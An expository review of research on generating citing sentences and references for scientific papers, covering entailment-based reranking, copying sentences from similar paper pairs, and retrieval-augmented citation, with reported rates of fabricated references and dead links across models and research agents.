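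Ranking can select a true sentence only if at least one candidate is true. The 20 candidates aren't independent, because they come from the same model with the same input. If the answer is in a part of the paper that the model never received, all 20 may be wrong, and even the best possible ranker would then choose a false sentence. The chance that at least one candidate is correct may therefore be lower than the 99% expected if each had an independent 22% chance of being correct (1 − 0.78²⁰ ≈ 0.993).

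### Ranking by entailment

Entity matching ignores how a sentence connects its terms, so other researchers have ranked candidates by entailment. A text entails a sentence if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the sentence. Programs trained on pairs of sentences can estimate the probability of this. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used five such programs to rank summaries of news articles. They gave a summary of n sentences the score

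score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

where each m is the highest probability that any one sentence of the article entails that sentence of the summary. One supporting sentence in the article is enough, but every sentence of the summary needs one.

Averaging can hide a false sentence among true ones. A summary whose three sentences have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 averages 0.70, so it ranks above a summary whose sentences all have 0.65. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) describes a checker that scores an answer by its least supported sentence, which would rank the second summary higher (0.65 against 0.20). SciGen writes only one sentence at a time, so the two methods give the same result for its candidates.

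Falke and colleagues paid online workers to label five candidate summaries for each of 200 articles. Only 107 of the articles had both correct and incorrect summaries among the five, so the choice of summary could affect accuracy only for those. The table shows how often an incorrect summary was ranked first for these 107 articles. It also shows the results of a simpler test, in which a program had to prefer the correct sentence to the incorrect one in each of 373 pairs.

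| Ranked by | Incorrect summary first (%) | Incorrect sentence preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The summarising model's own order | 42.1 | – |
| Chance | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| DA | 51.4 | 42.6 |
| SSE | 45.8 | 37.3 |
| ESIM | 39.3 | 32.4 |
| InferSent | 38.3 | 41.3 |
| BERT | 28.0 | 35.9 |
| People | – | 16.1 |

BERT, the strongest entailment program of the five, cut the share of incorrect summaries by a third. It replaced an incorrect summary with a correct one for 25 articles and did the reverse for 10. Ranking with two of the programs gave worse results than keeping the summarising model's own order. ESIM, the best at comparing single sentences, hardly helped with whole summaries.

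Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to choose among 100 candidates for each of 100 new articles, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Since 11 summaries improved and 14 got worse, the increase could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. They did not have BERT available for this final test, so we don't know whether BERT's gain would have lasted.

One of their examples shows why these programs fail. An article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. In a generated sentence, the house "was built for inspection". All five programs gave this sentence at least a 96% probability of following from the article, probably because nearly every word in it came from the article. Three of them gave the correct alternative a probability below 90%.

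*Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) used the same 373 pairs to test a program that checks each grammatical link between words separately, such as the link between a verb and its subject. This should help with a sentence like the one about Fraser's house, which links the right words in the wrong way. During training, a general entailment program steadily improved at judging entailment, but its accuracy at ranking summaries rose and fell. The link-checking program was more stable. A high score on a general entailment test is therefore a poor guide to how well a program will rank sentences about a paper.

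### Which candidates to rank, and what to rank them for

Many summarising models produce candidates by beam search, which keeps several of the most likely unfinished texts at each step and extends all of them. *AgreeSum* (2021) describes a system that summarises groups of articles and picks the candidate that the most articles entail. It notes that candidates from the same beam are usually similar, which limits how much ranking can help. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) checks entailment earlier, during the search itself. A program provisionally completes each unfinished text, estimates whether the source entails the result, and uses that estimate to decide which texts to continue. It can therefore drop a false claim before the model finishes the sentence.

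Other systems train a program to do the ranking. In *SummaReranker* (2022), one such program lowered the ROUGE scores of summaries of BBC articles. The problem disappeared when the training also included candidates from a version of beam search designed to give more varied results. So a trained ranker's performance can depend on how its training candidates were generated, and a new model may require retraining the ranker.

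*FactReranker* (2023) comes closest to a direct test of the idea behind SciGen's ranking. It summarises radiology reports, using a program to extract medical facts from each of ten candidate summaries. Ranking the candidates by how much their facts overlapped with the full report gave the worst ranking of all the methods compared. The trained ranker did better because it had learned which facts radiologists put in their summaries. The study used a variant of MRR to score the rankings, which is the usual use of MRR.

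That result concerns importance more than truth. A candidate with many facts from the report may be accurate and still include details that the radiologist thought too minor for a summary. The same probably applies to citing sentences. An author usually cites a paper for one point, and a sentence that mentions more of the paper's entities is no more likely to contain that point.

### Ranking by agreement

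A further approach compares the candidates with one another. Models tend to repeat what they know and to vary what they invent, as when models named different authors each time for a paper they had made up. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) lists several ways to measure such agreement. One of them takes an answer y and m other answers to the same question, and averages the entailment probabilities in both directions:

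EP = (1/m) × Σ [p(y entails yⱼ) + p(yⱼ entails y)] / 2

The method checks entailment in both directions because a specific sentence entails a vaguer one but not the reverse. "Metformin lowered blood sugar in old mice" entails "metformin lowered blood sugar in mice", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it doesn't give the mice's age. The method doesn't need the source document, so it is useful when the cited paper is behind a paywall. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, for example because most of its training text contradicts the paper.

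In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) scored summaries on how well they agreed with other summaries and with the source. For each news article, a model wrote 16 candidates and another 64 summaries for comparison. An entailment-based program called MENLI scored how well each candidate agreed with the 64, which takes 1,024 comparisons per article. A second program, either FENICE or FIZZ, split each candidate into separate facts and compared them with the article. The final score weighted agreement with the other summaries at 75% and agreement with the article at 25%.

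The table shows results for one collection of news articles, averaged over three older summarising models. MENLI measures agreement with a human-written summary, and FIZZ measures agreement with the article. Higher scores are better for both.

| Candidates ranked by | MENLI | FIZZ |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 4.46 | 39.36 |
| Article only (FENICE) | 5.96 | 55.83 |
| Summaries 75%, article 25% | 10.44 | 52.44 |
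| Other summaries only (MENLI) | 11.29 | 47.26 |

Every kind of ranking improved both the MENLI and FIZZ scores. But ranking by MENLI did best on MENLI, and ranking by FENICE did best on FIZZ, which works similarly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the output to a particular scoring program rather than from greater accuracy. With Llama 3, a newer model, the combined ranking raised the FIZZ score only from 24.98 to 28.50.

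Human raters saw much less difference. Three online workers each rated the factual accuracy of summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 5. The average was 4.79 without reranking and 4.87 with the combined ranking that used FENICE. The combined ranking that used FIZZ scored 4.77 and ranking by the other summaries alone scored 4.74, both slightly below the average without reranking. The workers rated summaries from a different setting, in which the unranked summaries were already better and the combined ranking had lowered the FIZZ score from 68.44 to 65.85. Soetedjo and colleagues report strong agreement among the workers, but they counted only the two who agreed most on each article, which makes agreement look higher than it was.

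The best weighting also changed between collections. With FENICE, a weight of 75% for the other summaries worked best on one set of news articles and 25% on another. Either setting would need to be tested on scientific papers before anyone could expect it to work well there.

### Sentences that exploit the scorer

The top-ranked candidate may score highest because it is true or because the scorer overrates it. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) treats ranking as an approximate search for the text that a scoring program rates highest. Such a search will tend to exploit any weakness in the program. Soetedjo and colleagues found, for instance, that MENLI slightly favours longer summaries, so ranking by it may select for length as well as accuracy.

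More candidates can make this worse. Suppose a scorer gives every true sentence 0.90, 1% of false sentences 0.99, and all other false sentences less than 0.90. If 80% of the candidates are false, a set of five will include at least one overrated sentence about 4% of the time, and a set of 100 about 55% of the time. Whenever this happens, an overrated sentence ranks first. Real candidates resemble one another, so the exact figures would differ, but the effect may help explain why ESIM slightly improved the choice among five summaries but not among 100.

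One safeguard is to measure the result with a program that wasn't used for the ranking, though even this can mislead when the programs are as similar as FENICE and FIZZ. Human judges who read the source are better. SciGen's ranking is especially easy to exploit because its highest score is so simple to reach. If the program divides by the number of matches, no sentence can score higher than one that mentions only the cited paper's top entity, even if what it says about that entity is false. A large set of candidates is likely to include such a sentence.

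## Is it safer to reuse the sentence that links the most similar pair of papers?

A program can link two papers by copying a sentence that a researcher has already published about a similar pair. Such sentences usually name specific methods or results, and most are probably true of the papers they describe. But a statement that is true of one paper may be false when the program applies it to another. Luu and colleagues compared copying with SciGen, their model that writes a new sentence for each pair of papers.

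### Finding the closest pair

The program looks for a citing-cited pair, meaning two papers, one of which cites the other, together with the sentence that links them. It compares papers by their abstracts. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, computes an embedding for each token in an abstract, and the program averages these into one embedding for the whole abstract. For a new citing paper S and a new cited paper C, it then takes four steps:

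1. Find the papers in the training data whose abstracts are most similar to that of C. Call each of these N_C.
2. Look up the papers that cite each N_C. Call each of these N_S.
3. Score every pair by how similar its two papers are to S and C.
4. Copy the sentence in which N_S cites N_C from the pair with the highest score.

The score is

score = α × cos(S, N_S) + β × cos(C, N_C)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and the weights α and β set how much each similarity counts. Suppose the program has found two pairs:

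| Pair | Similarity of citing papers | Similarity of cited papers | Score if α = 1, β = 1 | Score if α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 2.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 2.05 |

With equal weights, the program copies the sentence from pair B. If α is 2, it copies the one from pair A. The choice switches from B to A when α is about 1.17 times β. Only this ratio matters, because doubling both weights doubles every score.

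Pair A is probably riskier, since citing sentences often describe the cited paper, and pair A's cited paper is not very similar to C. But a close match can also produce a false statement. In the fictitious study by Hale and Brandt, metformin did not lengthen the lives of old mice. The most similar cited paper might be a study in which another drug did. The two abstracts would share most of their vocabulary, but the copied sentence would attribute the opposite result to Hale and Brandt.

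A copied sentence can also misdescribe the new citing paper. One sentence in SciGen's data comes from a machine translation paper that cites a method for searching images and videos. In it, the researchers say they calculate the similarity of every possible pair of sentences. If the program copied it into a paper about searching photographs, the reference might suit the paper, but the remark about sentences would be wrong.

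Luu and colleagues first set both weights to 1, then used minimum error rate training, a method from machine translation, to adjust them for the highest BLEU score on examples set aside for tuning. This therefore favoured sentences that shared words with the real citing sentence, whether or not they were true of the new papers.

They also removed every training sentence that cited a paper in the test set. This prevented SciGen from memorising the answers, but it also meant that every copied sentence in the test described the wrong cited paper. In everyday use, a program could often find an existing sentence about the right one.

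### Similar BLEU scores, different accuracy

The table compares copying with the version of SciGen that received the citing paper's introduction and the cited paper's abstract.

| Method | BLEU, all test examples | BLEU, language technology only |
|---|---|---|
| SciGen | 9.92 | 11.22 |
| Copying, equal weights | 9.93 | 10.50 |
| Copying, tuned weights | 10.23 | 10.29 |

Tuning gave copying a small lead on the full test set but lowered its score in language technology. The similarity of the citing papers hardly mattered, since the program still scored 9.79 when it compared only the cited papers.

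Luu and colleagues then asked 37 language technology researchers, most of them graduate students, to judge 50 sentences of each kind. The researchers saw both papers' abstracts and answered yes or no on whether each sentence was correct and whether it was specific. They could skip any sentence they felt unsure about.

| Sentence | Correct (%) | Specific (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the closest pair | 46.3 | 74.8 | 40.0 |
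| Generated by SciGen | 64.0 | 72.3 | 55.0 |
| Written by the paper's own authors | 72.1 | 81.4 | 68.0 |

Copied sentences were correct less often than generated ones, even though people had written them. They were slightly more specific, but that difference could be due to chance, and specific details don't help when they belong to another paper.

Luu and colleagues report all the differences in correctness as statistically significant (p < 0.01). They collected just over 800 judgments, about 133 for each combination of sentence type and question. At that sample size, the difference between copied and generated sentences is significant in a standard test (p ≈ 0.004), but the one between generated sentences and the authors' own is not (p ≈ 0.16). Several researchers judged the same sentences, so the judgments aren't independent, and even the first result is less certain than its p-value suggests.

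### Human sentences with the wrong papers

To test how far these judgments could be trusted, Luu and colleagues swapped the cited paper for a random one as a control. They also tried swapping the citing paper, and both papers at once.

| Papers shown with the authors' sentence | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Both right | 72.1 |
| Wrong cited paper | 45.8 |
| Wrong citing paper | 46.9 |
| Both wrong | 17.6 |

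Copied sentences scored 46.3%, only about as well as human sentences where one of the two papers was wrong. A copied sentence was written about two different papers, so the 17.6% for two random papers may be a fairer comparison. Against that score, searching for a similar pair clearly helped.

The control produced only 107 judgments across the three mismatched conditions, or about 36 for each, so a result of 46% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 62%. Some of the mismatched sentences may also have been true by chance, since a general remark about neural networks can fit hundreds of papers.

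### Why full-text readers accept fewer sentences

The researchers who read abstracts accepted 64% of SciGen's sentences, while the two developers who consulted the full papers rated only 22% correct, or 36% counting vague ones. An abstract summarizes a paper but leaves out most of the data, settings and smaller findings. Suppose a sentence states that Hale and Brandt gave their mice metformin for 12 weeks. If the abstract doesn't mention the length of treatment, a reader may accept the sentence because it sounds plausible. Someone with the full paper can check the figure.

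True sentences can also look false to judges who see only the abstracts. The researchers rejected more than a quarter of the authors' own sentences, which Luu and colleagues attribute partly to the missing full texts. *Cited Text Spans for Scientific Citation Text Generation* (Li, Lee and Ouyang, 2023) describes the same problem in earlier research, where judges found human-written citing sentences less relevant to the cited abstract than machine-written ones. When Li and colleagues also gave judges passages from the body of the cited paper, the human-written sentences averaged 4.04 out of 5 for relevance.

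Readers also respond to things other than accuracy. In Luu and colleagues' test, researchers marked as incorrect 41.1% of the authors' sentences that had grammatical errors, compared with 25.4% of those that didn't. This helps language models, which rarely make such errors. In Li and colleagues' study, judges raised their overall rating of the authors' sentences from 3.87 to 4.16 after learning which sentences the authors had written, and lowered their ratings of the generated ones.

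Luu and colleagues did not check the copied sentences against the full papers. The readers who judged them from abstracts were probably too lenient here as well, so the true share of correct sentences may be well below 46.3%.

### Earlier citing sentences as context

Later systems often give earlier citing sentences to a language model as examples or background instead of copying one. These sentences can be about the same cited paper, which avoids the main fault of copying from a similar pair. But if an earlier author misdescribed the paper, the model may repeat the mistake.

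Şahinuç, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Task Exploration with LLMs*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write paragraphs that each discussed one cited paper. The models received either the abstracts of the citing and cited papers alone, or those abstracts plus a sentence from a different paper that cited the same work and a short statement of why the author was citing it. For 30 paragraphs, annotators counted how many facts from the real paragraph appeared in the generated one. The extra input raised the share of these facts from 35% to 49% for GPT-3.5 and from 40% to 45% for Llama 2.

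These figures measure coverage rather than accuracy. A paragraph can include half of the author's facts and still add several false ones. The test also gave the models help that a real user couldn't provide. Şahinuç and colleagues chose the example sentence that was most similar to the real paragraph, and had another model use that paragraph to infer the reason for citing. They also noticed that when abstracts were uninformative, people wrote short paragraphs with little content, while the models made things up.

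Li and Ouyang (2024), in *Explaining Relationships Among Research Papers*, measured accuracy more directly. They had GPT-3.5 write two kinds of summary from the sentences in which papers cited one another, one describing how two particular papers were related and the other how researchers generally used a cited paper. GPT-4 then wrote a related-work section, which discusses earlier research. Each of 27 experts read versions of this section for a paper whose references they knew well, and counted the inaccurate statements.

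| Added to summaries of the cited papers | Errors per section | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 20 |
| Relationships between papers | 0.81 | 22 |
| How researchers use each paper | 0.44 | 12 |
| Both | 0.70 | 19 |
| Both, and passages from the cited papers | 0.89 | 24 |

Describing how researchers use a paper gave the fewest errors, but adding the relationships removed most of the benefit. With so few errors, the difference between 12 and 20 could easily be chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence that earlier citing sentences make a model more accurate.

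The approach also fails for a paper that nobody has cited yet. *GRASP* (Li and Ouyang, 2026), a later paper by Ouyang and a different Li, calls this the cold-start problem. It affects new papers most, which are also the least likely to be in a model's training data. GRASP avoids the problem by extracting claims from the cited papers and labelling each pair of papers as supporting, contrasting or neutral. It still needs a separate step to correct invented author names and years.

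### Passages from the cited paper

Copying is safer when the text comes from the cited paper itself. *Assembling the CREW* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes older systems that built related-work sections from sentences in the cited papers. The results were generally faithful to the sources but repetitive and badly organised. An author who used this text without quotation marks would also be plagiarising.

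Li, Lee and Ouyang instead trained a model to write a new sentence from passages in the cited paper. They argue that training on abstracts teaches a model to invent details, because authors often cite a finding from the body of a paper, and a model that sees only the abstract still has to reproduce the author's sentence.

They measured the effect with an entailment program that estimates the probability that a text does not contradict a sentence. One of their models scored 0.745 when it wrote from abstracts and between 0.940 and 0.959 when it wrote from passages.

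The improvement in accuracy may be smaller than these scores suggest. Li and colleagues compared each sentence with the input the model had received, which was abstracts for one group and passages for the other. Even the real, human-written sentences scored only 0.868 against abstracts, compared with 0.949 to 0.964 against passages, so part of the gap comes from the text used for comparison. The score also doesn't penalise an invented detail that the passage neither supports nor contradicts.

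Choosing the right passages is difficult. Li and colleagues tried three ways of searching the cited paper:

- with the real citing sentence, which is possible only in a test
- with keywords, which a user would supply in practice but which they extracted from the real sentence
- with the text that comes just before the citation

Only the last of these is fully automatic. In one example, the preceding text mentioned "end-to-end generation models", but the author then cited a paper for combining "content selection" and "surface realization", two steps that the preceding text gave no hint of. Across the test set, about 65% of the sentences found automatically came from introductions and abstracts, and fewer than 1% came from sections on experimental results, compared with about 6% with keywords. Automatic searches thus tended to return the same general material that earlier systems had used.

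This difficulty may explain why adding passages produced the most errors in Li and Ouyang's 2024 experiment. GPT-4 first wrote a draft, and the program then searched the cited papers for sentences that shared words with the draft. If the draft misdescribed a paper, the search could return passages related to the mistake rather than ones that would correct it. Thirty per cent of the experts found the version with passages less factual than the one without, although 44% thought it was better written.

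Giving a model the full papers avoids choosing passages in advance. In *Select, Read, and Write*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) divided the work among three agents. The first picks a section to read, the second adds what matters to shared notes, and the third writes the related-work section from those notes. To decide what to read next, one version moves between papers that other authors have cited in the same sentence, and another follows direct citations from paper to paper.

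A language model used as a judge gave the GPT-4o version that followed direct citations an average rating of 3.87, compared with 3.69 for writing from abstracts and 3.68 for putting all the full texts into the prompt at once. More text alone therefore did not improve the rating. The ratings covered completeness, logic and relevance, but not whether the statements were true. Dang and colleagues trained their agents with rewards based mainly on similarity to a human-written section. Like tuning for BLEU, this encourages resemblance to that section rather than agreement with the sources.

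Other evaluations now check individual claims. *ScholarStack* (2026) compares each claim with the original references and labels it true, false, unverifiable or "wrong citation". The last label would fit many sentences copied from a similar pair, because they may be accurate only about the paper they came from.

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RWGBench*, tested whether GPT-5.5 writes well-supported sentences when it already has the right papers. For each of 100 machine learning papers, they gave the model the titles and abstracts of the works its authors had cited. A program compared each citing sentence with the abstract of the cited paper and scored it 1 if the abstract supported it, 0 if the abstract contradicted it and 0.5 otherwise. GPT-5.5 averaged between 0.55 and 0.67, depending on the instructions, while the sections written by the papers' authors averaged 0.87. When GPT-5.5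 had to choose papers from search results instead, its best average was 0.69, so supplying the right references did not improve this score.

A sentence that the abstract neither supports nor contradicts gets 0.5, so a score near 0.5 doesn't mean that half the sentences are false. Some of these sentences may describe the citing paper, which the cited paper's abstract wouldn't cover. But GPT-5.5 received only the abstracts of the cited papers, so any other details about those papers must have come from its parametric memory or from guessing.

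## Does letting the model search the literature stop the errors?

A model that searches for papers before it writes can cite work it hasn't memorised, including work published after its training. This should reduce fabricated references, and in several tests it does. But the model can still choose an unsuitable paper from the results or copy its details incorrectly.

### How a program finds a paper to cite

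Programs that suggest references existed before chatbots. In *Local Citation Recommendation with Hierarchical-Attention Text Encoder and SciBERT-based Reranking*, Gu, Gao and Hahnloser (2021) built one that fills in a missing reference. It takes about 200 characters of text around the gap, plus the citing paper's title and abstract, and looks for the paper that the author cited there.

The search has two stages. In the first, the program computes an embedding for the query and finds the papers with the closest embeddings. This is fast because the program has already computed the papers' embeddings. But each of those embeddings summarizes a paper without taking the query into account, so the result is only a rough shortlist.

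In the second stage, a reranker puts the shortlist in a better order. Gu and colleagues used SciBERT, which Luu and colleagues had used to compare abstracts. It reads the query and one candidate's title and abstract as a single text, then scores the pair from 0 to 1. This lets it compare particular words in the query with particular words in the abstract, but it has to run again for every candidate. In a collection of 1.66 million arXiv papers, the first stage took 8 milliseconds, while reranking 2,000 candidates took 13.4 seconds. At that speed, reranking the whole collection would take about three hours for each missing reference.

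Both stages learn from examples that contain a query q, the paper d⁺ that the author cited, and another paper d⁻ that the author did not cite. Training tries to reduce the loss

L = max[s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + m, 0]

where s is the score and m is a margin, which Gu and colleagues set to 0.1 for the reranker. If the cited paper scores 0.80 and the other one 0.75, the loss is 0.05, and training adjusts the model to widen the gap. If the other paper scores 0.60, the loss is zero and nothing changes. The model thus learns to predict what authors cite. A paper that would have served just as well counts as a wrong answer.

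The table gives the reranker's mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which would be 1 if the right paper always came first. The last column shows how often the full two-stage system put the right paper in its top ten suggestions.

| Collection | Papers | MRR of the reranker | Right paper in the top ten, complete system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullTextPeerRead | 4,837 | 0.536 | 75.7 |
| ACL-200 | 19,776 | 0.531 | 63.3 |
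| RefSeer | 624,957 | 0.380 | 45.4 |
| arXiv | 1,661,201 | 0.278 | 43.9 |

The MRR scores somewhat overstate how well the system performs, because the right paper was always among the candidates. For three of the collections, Gu and colleagues took the candidates from a standard keyword search called BM25 and added the right paper by hand if the search had missed it. On arXiv, BM25 missed it for about 24% of the queries, even with 2,000 candidates. Without this addition, the system left the right arXiv paper out of its top ten more than half the time, as the last column shows.

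Zheng and colleagues published a newer test in January 2026, using 554,719 computer science papers. Their program takes a paper's title and abstract and searches for the works that the paper cites. They trained an embedding model with eight billion parameters on 400,000 pairs of citing and cited papers. It reached an MRR of 0.323, compared with 0.219 for the same model before this training and 0.144 for BM25. A system would score 0.323 if the first correct paper always ranked about third in its results.

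The first 50 results still contained only 13.9% of the works in the reference lists, which is far from everything an author needs. The MRR isn't comparable with the 2021 figures, because finding any one of a paper's references is easier than finding the particular one that belongs in a gap.

### Real papers that don't fit

A program can't fabricate a reference if it can only choose from a list of real papers and copies the chosen record directly. This guarantee fails if the list contains false entries, as Google Scholar's does, or if a language model reads the search results and writes the references itself instead of copying the records.

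Zheng and colleagues tested this second arrangement. They put the top search results into the prompt, had each model write a list of titles, and counted how many titles didn't belong to a real paper.

| Model | Invented without search (%) | Invented with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 23.7 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.8 | 11.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues' own 30-billion-parameter model | 17.4 | 4.9 |

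Search reduced invented references by 42% to 72%, but every model still invented some. The set-up encouraged this. The main experiments supplied five or ten papers but scored lists of up to 40 titles, so most of a long list had to come from what the model remembered from training. One of the prompts told the model to "generate realistic and relevant reference titles", which is close to asking it to invent them.

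A model can also do worse with poor search results than with no search. Zheng and colleagues replaced the retrieved papers with irrelevant ones and counted how many of the author's real references appeared among a model's first 20 titles. GPT-5 found 7.1% of them with good search results, 6.1% with no search and 5.5% with only irrelevant results. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 6.4%, 3.8% and 3.1%. Both models presumably relied on the irrelevant papers.

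A stricter system can prevent the model from adding references of its own. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a system for drafting scientific manuscripts. Its developers tested it on subtopics that the supplied sources did not cover. Given an ordinary instruction to cite sources, GPT-5.2 fabricated 34 of its 135 references (25.2%). Seven had arXiv identifiers that don't exist, and 27 combined a real identifier with the wrong authors or year. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, wrote confidently about all 60 of these subtopics without citing anything, which is arguably worse for a reader. With the system's restrictions in place, none of the two models' 168 references were fabricated. With a sample this small, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

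Checking that a reference exists does not show that it is relevant. *BizSage* (2026), which describes a system for business research, checked every reference in 20 literature surveys from that system and 20 from each of two others, InternAgent-1.5 and EvoScientist. None of BizSage's 894 references were fabricated, compared with five of InternAgent-1.5's and two of EvoScientist's. But about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real references came from unrelated fields.

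### OpenScholar

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built a model called OpenScholar to answer questions using the scientific literature. They described it in *Nature* in February 2026. OpenScholar searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers, writes an answer and cites the papers it used. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the search index contains passages from the full texts, so the model can use findings that abstracts leave out. OpenScholar also assesses its own output to improve it.

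The University of Washington's *In a study AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026) reports that the OpenScholar team first tried combining a model with Google's search results. Akari Asai, the lead author, recalls that this version might cite papers that weren't the most relevant, rely on a single paper or "pull from a blog post randomly". To test the finished system, the team collected 3,000 questions, along with 250 long answers by experts in computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience.

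GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, fabricated between 78% and 90% of its references. OpenScholar, which searches the literature, cited sources about as accurately as human experts. Sixteen scientists also compared the models' answers with expert-written ones.

| Answers from | Preferred to the expert's answer (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32 |
| OpenScholar | 51 |
| GPT-4o with OpenScholar's search and citation methods | 70 |

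The first and last rows are the most informative because both use the same underlying model. Adding the search and citation methods more than doubled the share of wins. But preference doesn't measure accuracy, and the scientists may have favoured longer answers. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that answers from the two versions with search averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts. The study attributes these versions' advantage mainly to the greater breadth and depth of their information.

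OpenScholar's lead in correctness was much smaller than its lead in references. It was 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2, another program that summarises the literature, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary. One likely reason is that a model can often give roughly the right answer from memory without being able to name a real source, as with the efficacy figure for the mRNA vaccine, so search improves the references more than the content.

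According to Nature Asia (2026), OpenScholar's developers think systems built on language models can't fully automate literature reviews. Their follow-up, DR Tulu, runs several searches in a row and writes longer reports.

### Research agents on the open web

Companies sell similar tools, called "deep research" agents, which run many searches, read the pages they find and write a long report with links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested two of these agents and eight models that use ordinary web search on up to 100 research questions in English and Chinese.

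A program tried to open each link. If a link failed, the program looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. It classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, which showed that the link had once worked, and as invented if there was no copy.

| Model | Links | Dead (%) | Of all links, invented (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
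| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |

The two agents together invented 10.7% of their links, and the eight ordinary models 4.8%. This doesn't mean that research agents are generally worse, because Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the ordinary models. A better comparison is Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the agent, since it invented 4.8% of its links with ordinary search and 13.3% as an agent. As an agent, it gave 113 links per question, about 15 of them invented.

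The researchers suggest that an agent may blend the patterns of several addresses it has seen into one that doesn't exist, and that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to pages it has visited. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers had no access to either company's software. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale, meaning they had once worked, which suggests that the agent took them from a slightly outdated search index. GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models gave no stale links, and all their dead links appeared to be made up by the models.

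The researchers describe these rates as lower bounds, partly because they excluded links that websites had blocked their program from opening. But the test would count a real page as invented if it disappeared before anyone archived it, which pushes the estimate up. The test also doesn't check whether a working link leads to a page that supports the sentence citing it.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots mostly cite links their search returned, but also add some from the model's training memory. Both kinds of link included hallucinations, so links from search are safer than links from memory only in some respects.

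In the same study of invented links, three newer models could use a small program called urlhealth to test their links and replace the ones that failed. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another count in the study classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is hard to reconcile with only 0.6% being dead. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, although most of a sample of these worked in a real browser.

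Checking links helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, ran the checks but kept proposing links that had already failed, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. About 7.5% of its final links were dead.

### When the user names the paper

In April 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested an easier task. They gave a model the title and first author of a paper and asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic records. The model only had to find the paper and copy its details, not decide what to cite.

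The study used 931 papers from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Of these, 393 were among the most cited in their fields, 347 had hardly any citations, and 191 dated from 2025 or 2026. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each produced a reference for every paper, using their developers' own web search. A program compared nine fields of each reference with the official records and accepted the details of any published version, such as a preprint or a journal article. A language model judged the 6% of fields that simple rules couldn't settle.

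The models got 83.6% of the reference fields right. They left out 10.1%, got 3.5% partly right and invented 1.8%, and the other 1.0% belonged to a different paper or version. Only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. If errors were independent across the nine fields, that share would have been about 20% (0.836⁹), so errors tend to occur together in the same references.

Very few references described the wrong paper altogether. Of the 1,372 with at least one error, 895 had only one or two wrong or missing fields, and just 14 had three or more fields from another source. When the model could search and the title was known, corrupted references had largely replaced fabricated ones.

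The share of completely correct references depends on how strictly one counts. The program accepted an author list if the first author's surname was right, and the prompt had usually supplied that name. Requiring all the surnames lowered author accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%, although some of the extra failures were only differences in spelling or accents. The count was stricter for titles. Only 80.6% were fully right, even though the prompt contained the title, and most of the others differed only in formatting.

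The age and fame of a paper mattered more than the choice of model. The table gives the percentage of fields that were right.

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 91.7 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
| Rarely cited | 81.4 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 82.0 |
| Recent | 56.9 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 65.0 |

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. For recent papers, between 23% and 39% of the references were completely correct, depending on the model. Accuracy dropped most for page numbers, from 93.2% to 41.4%, while for authors it dropped only from 97.3% to 79.8%.

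Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they search. The models searched for 97.4% of the papers, so a failure to search can't explain the errors. Often a model seemed to find the right paper and then write the details from memory instead of copying them. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because the developers' software doesn't show where each detail came from.

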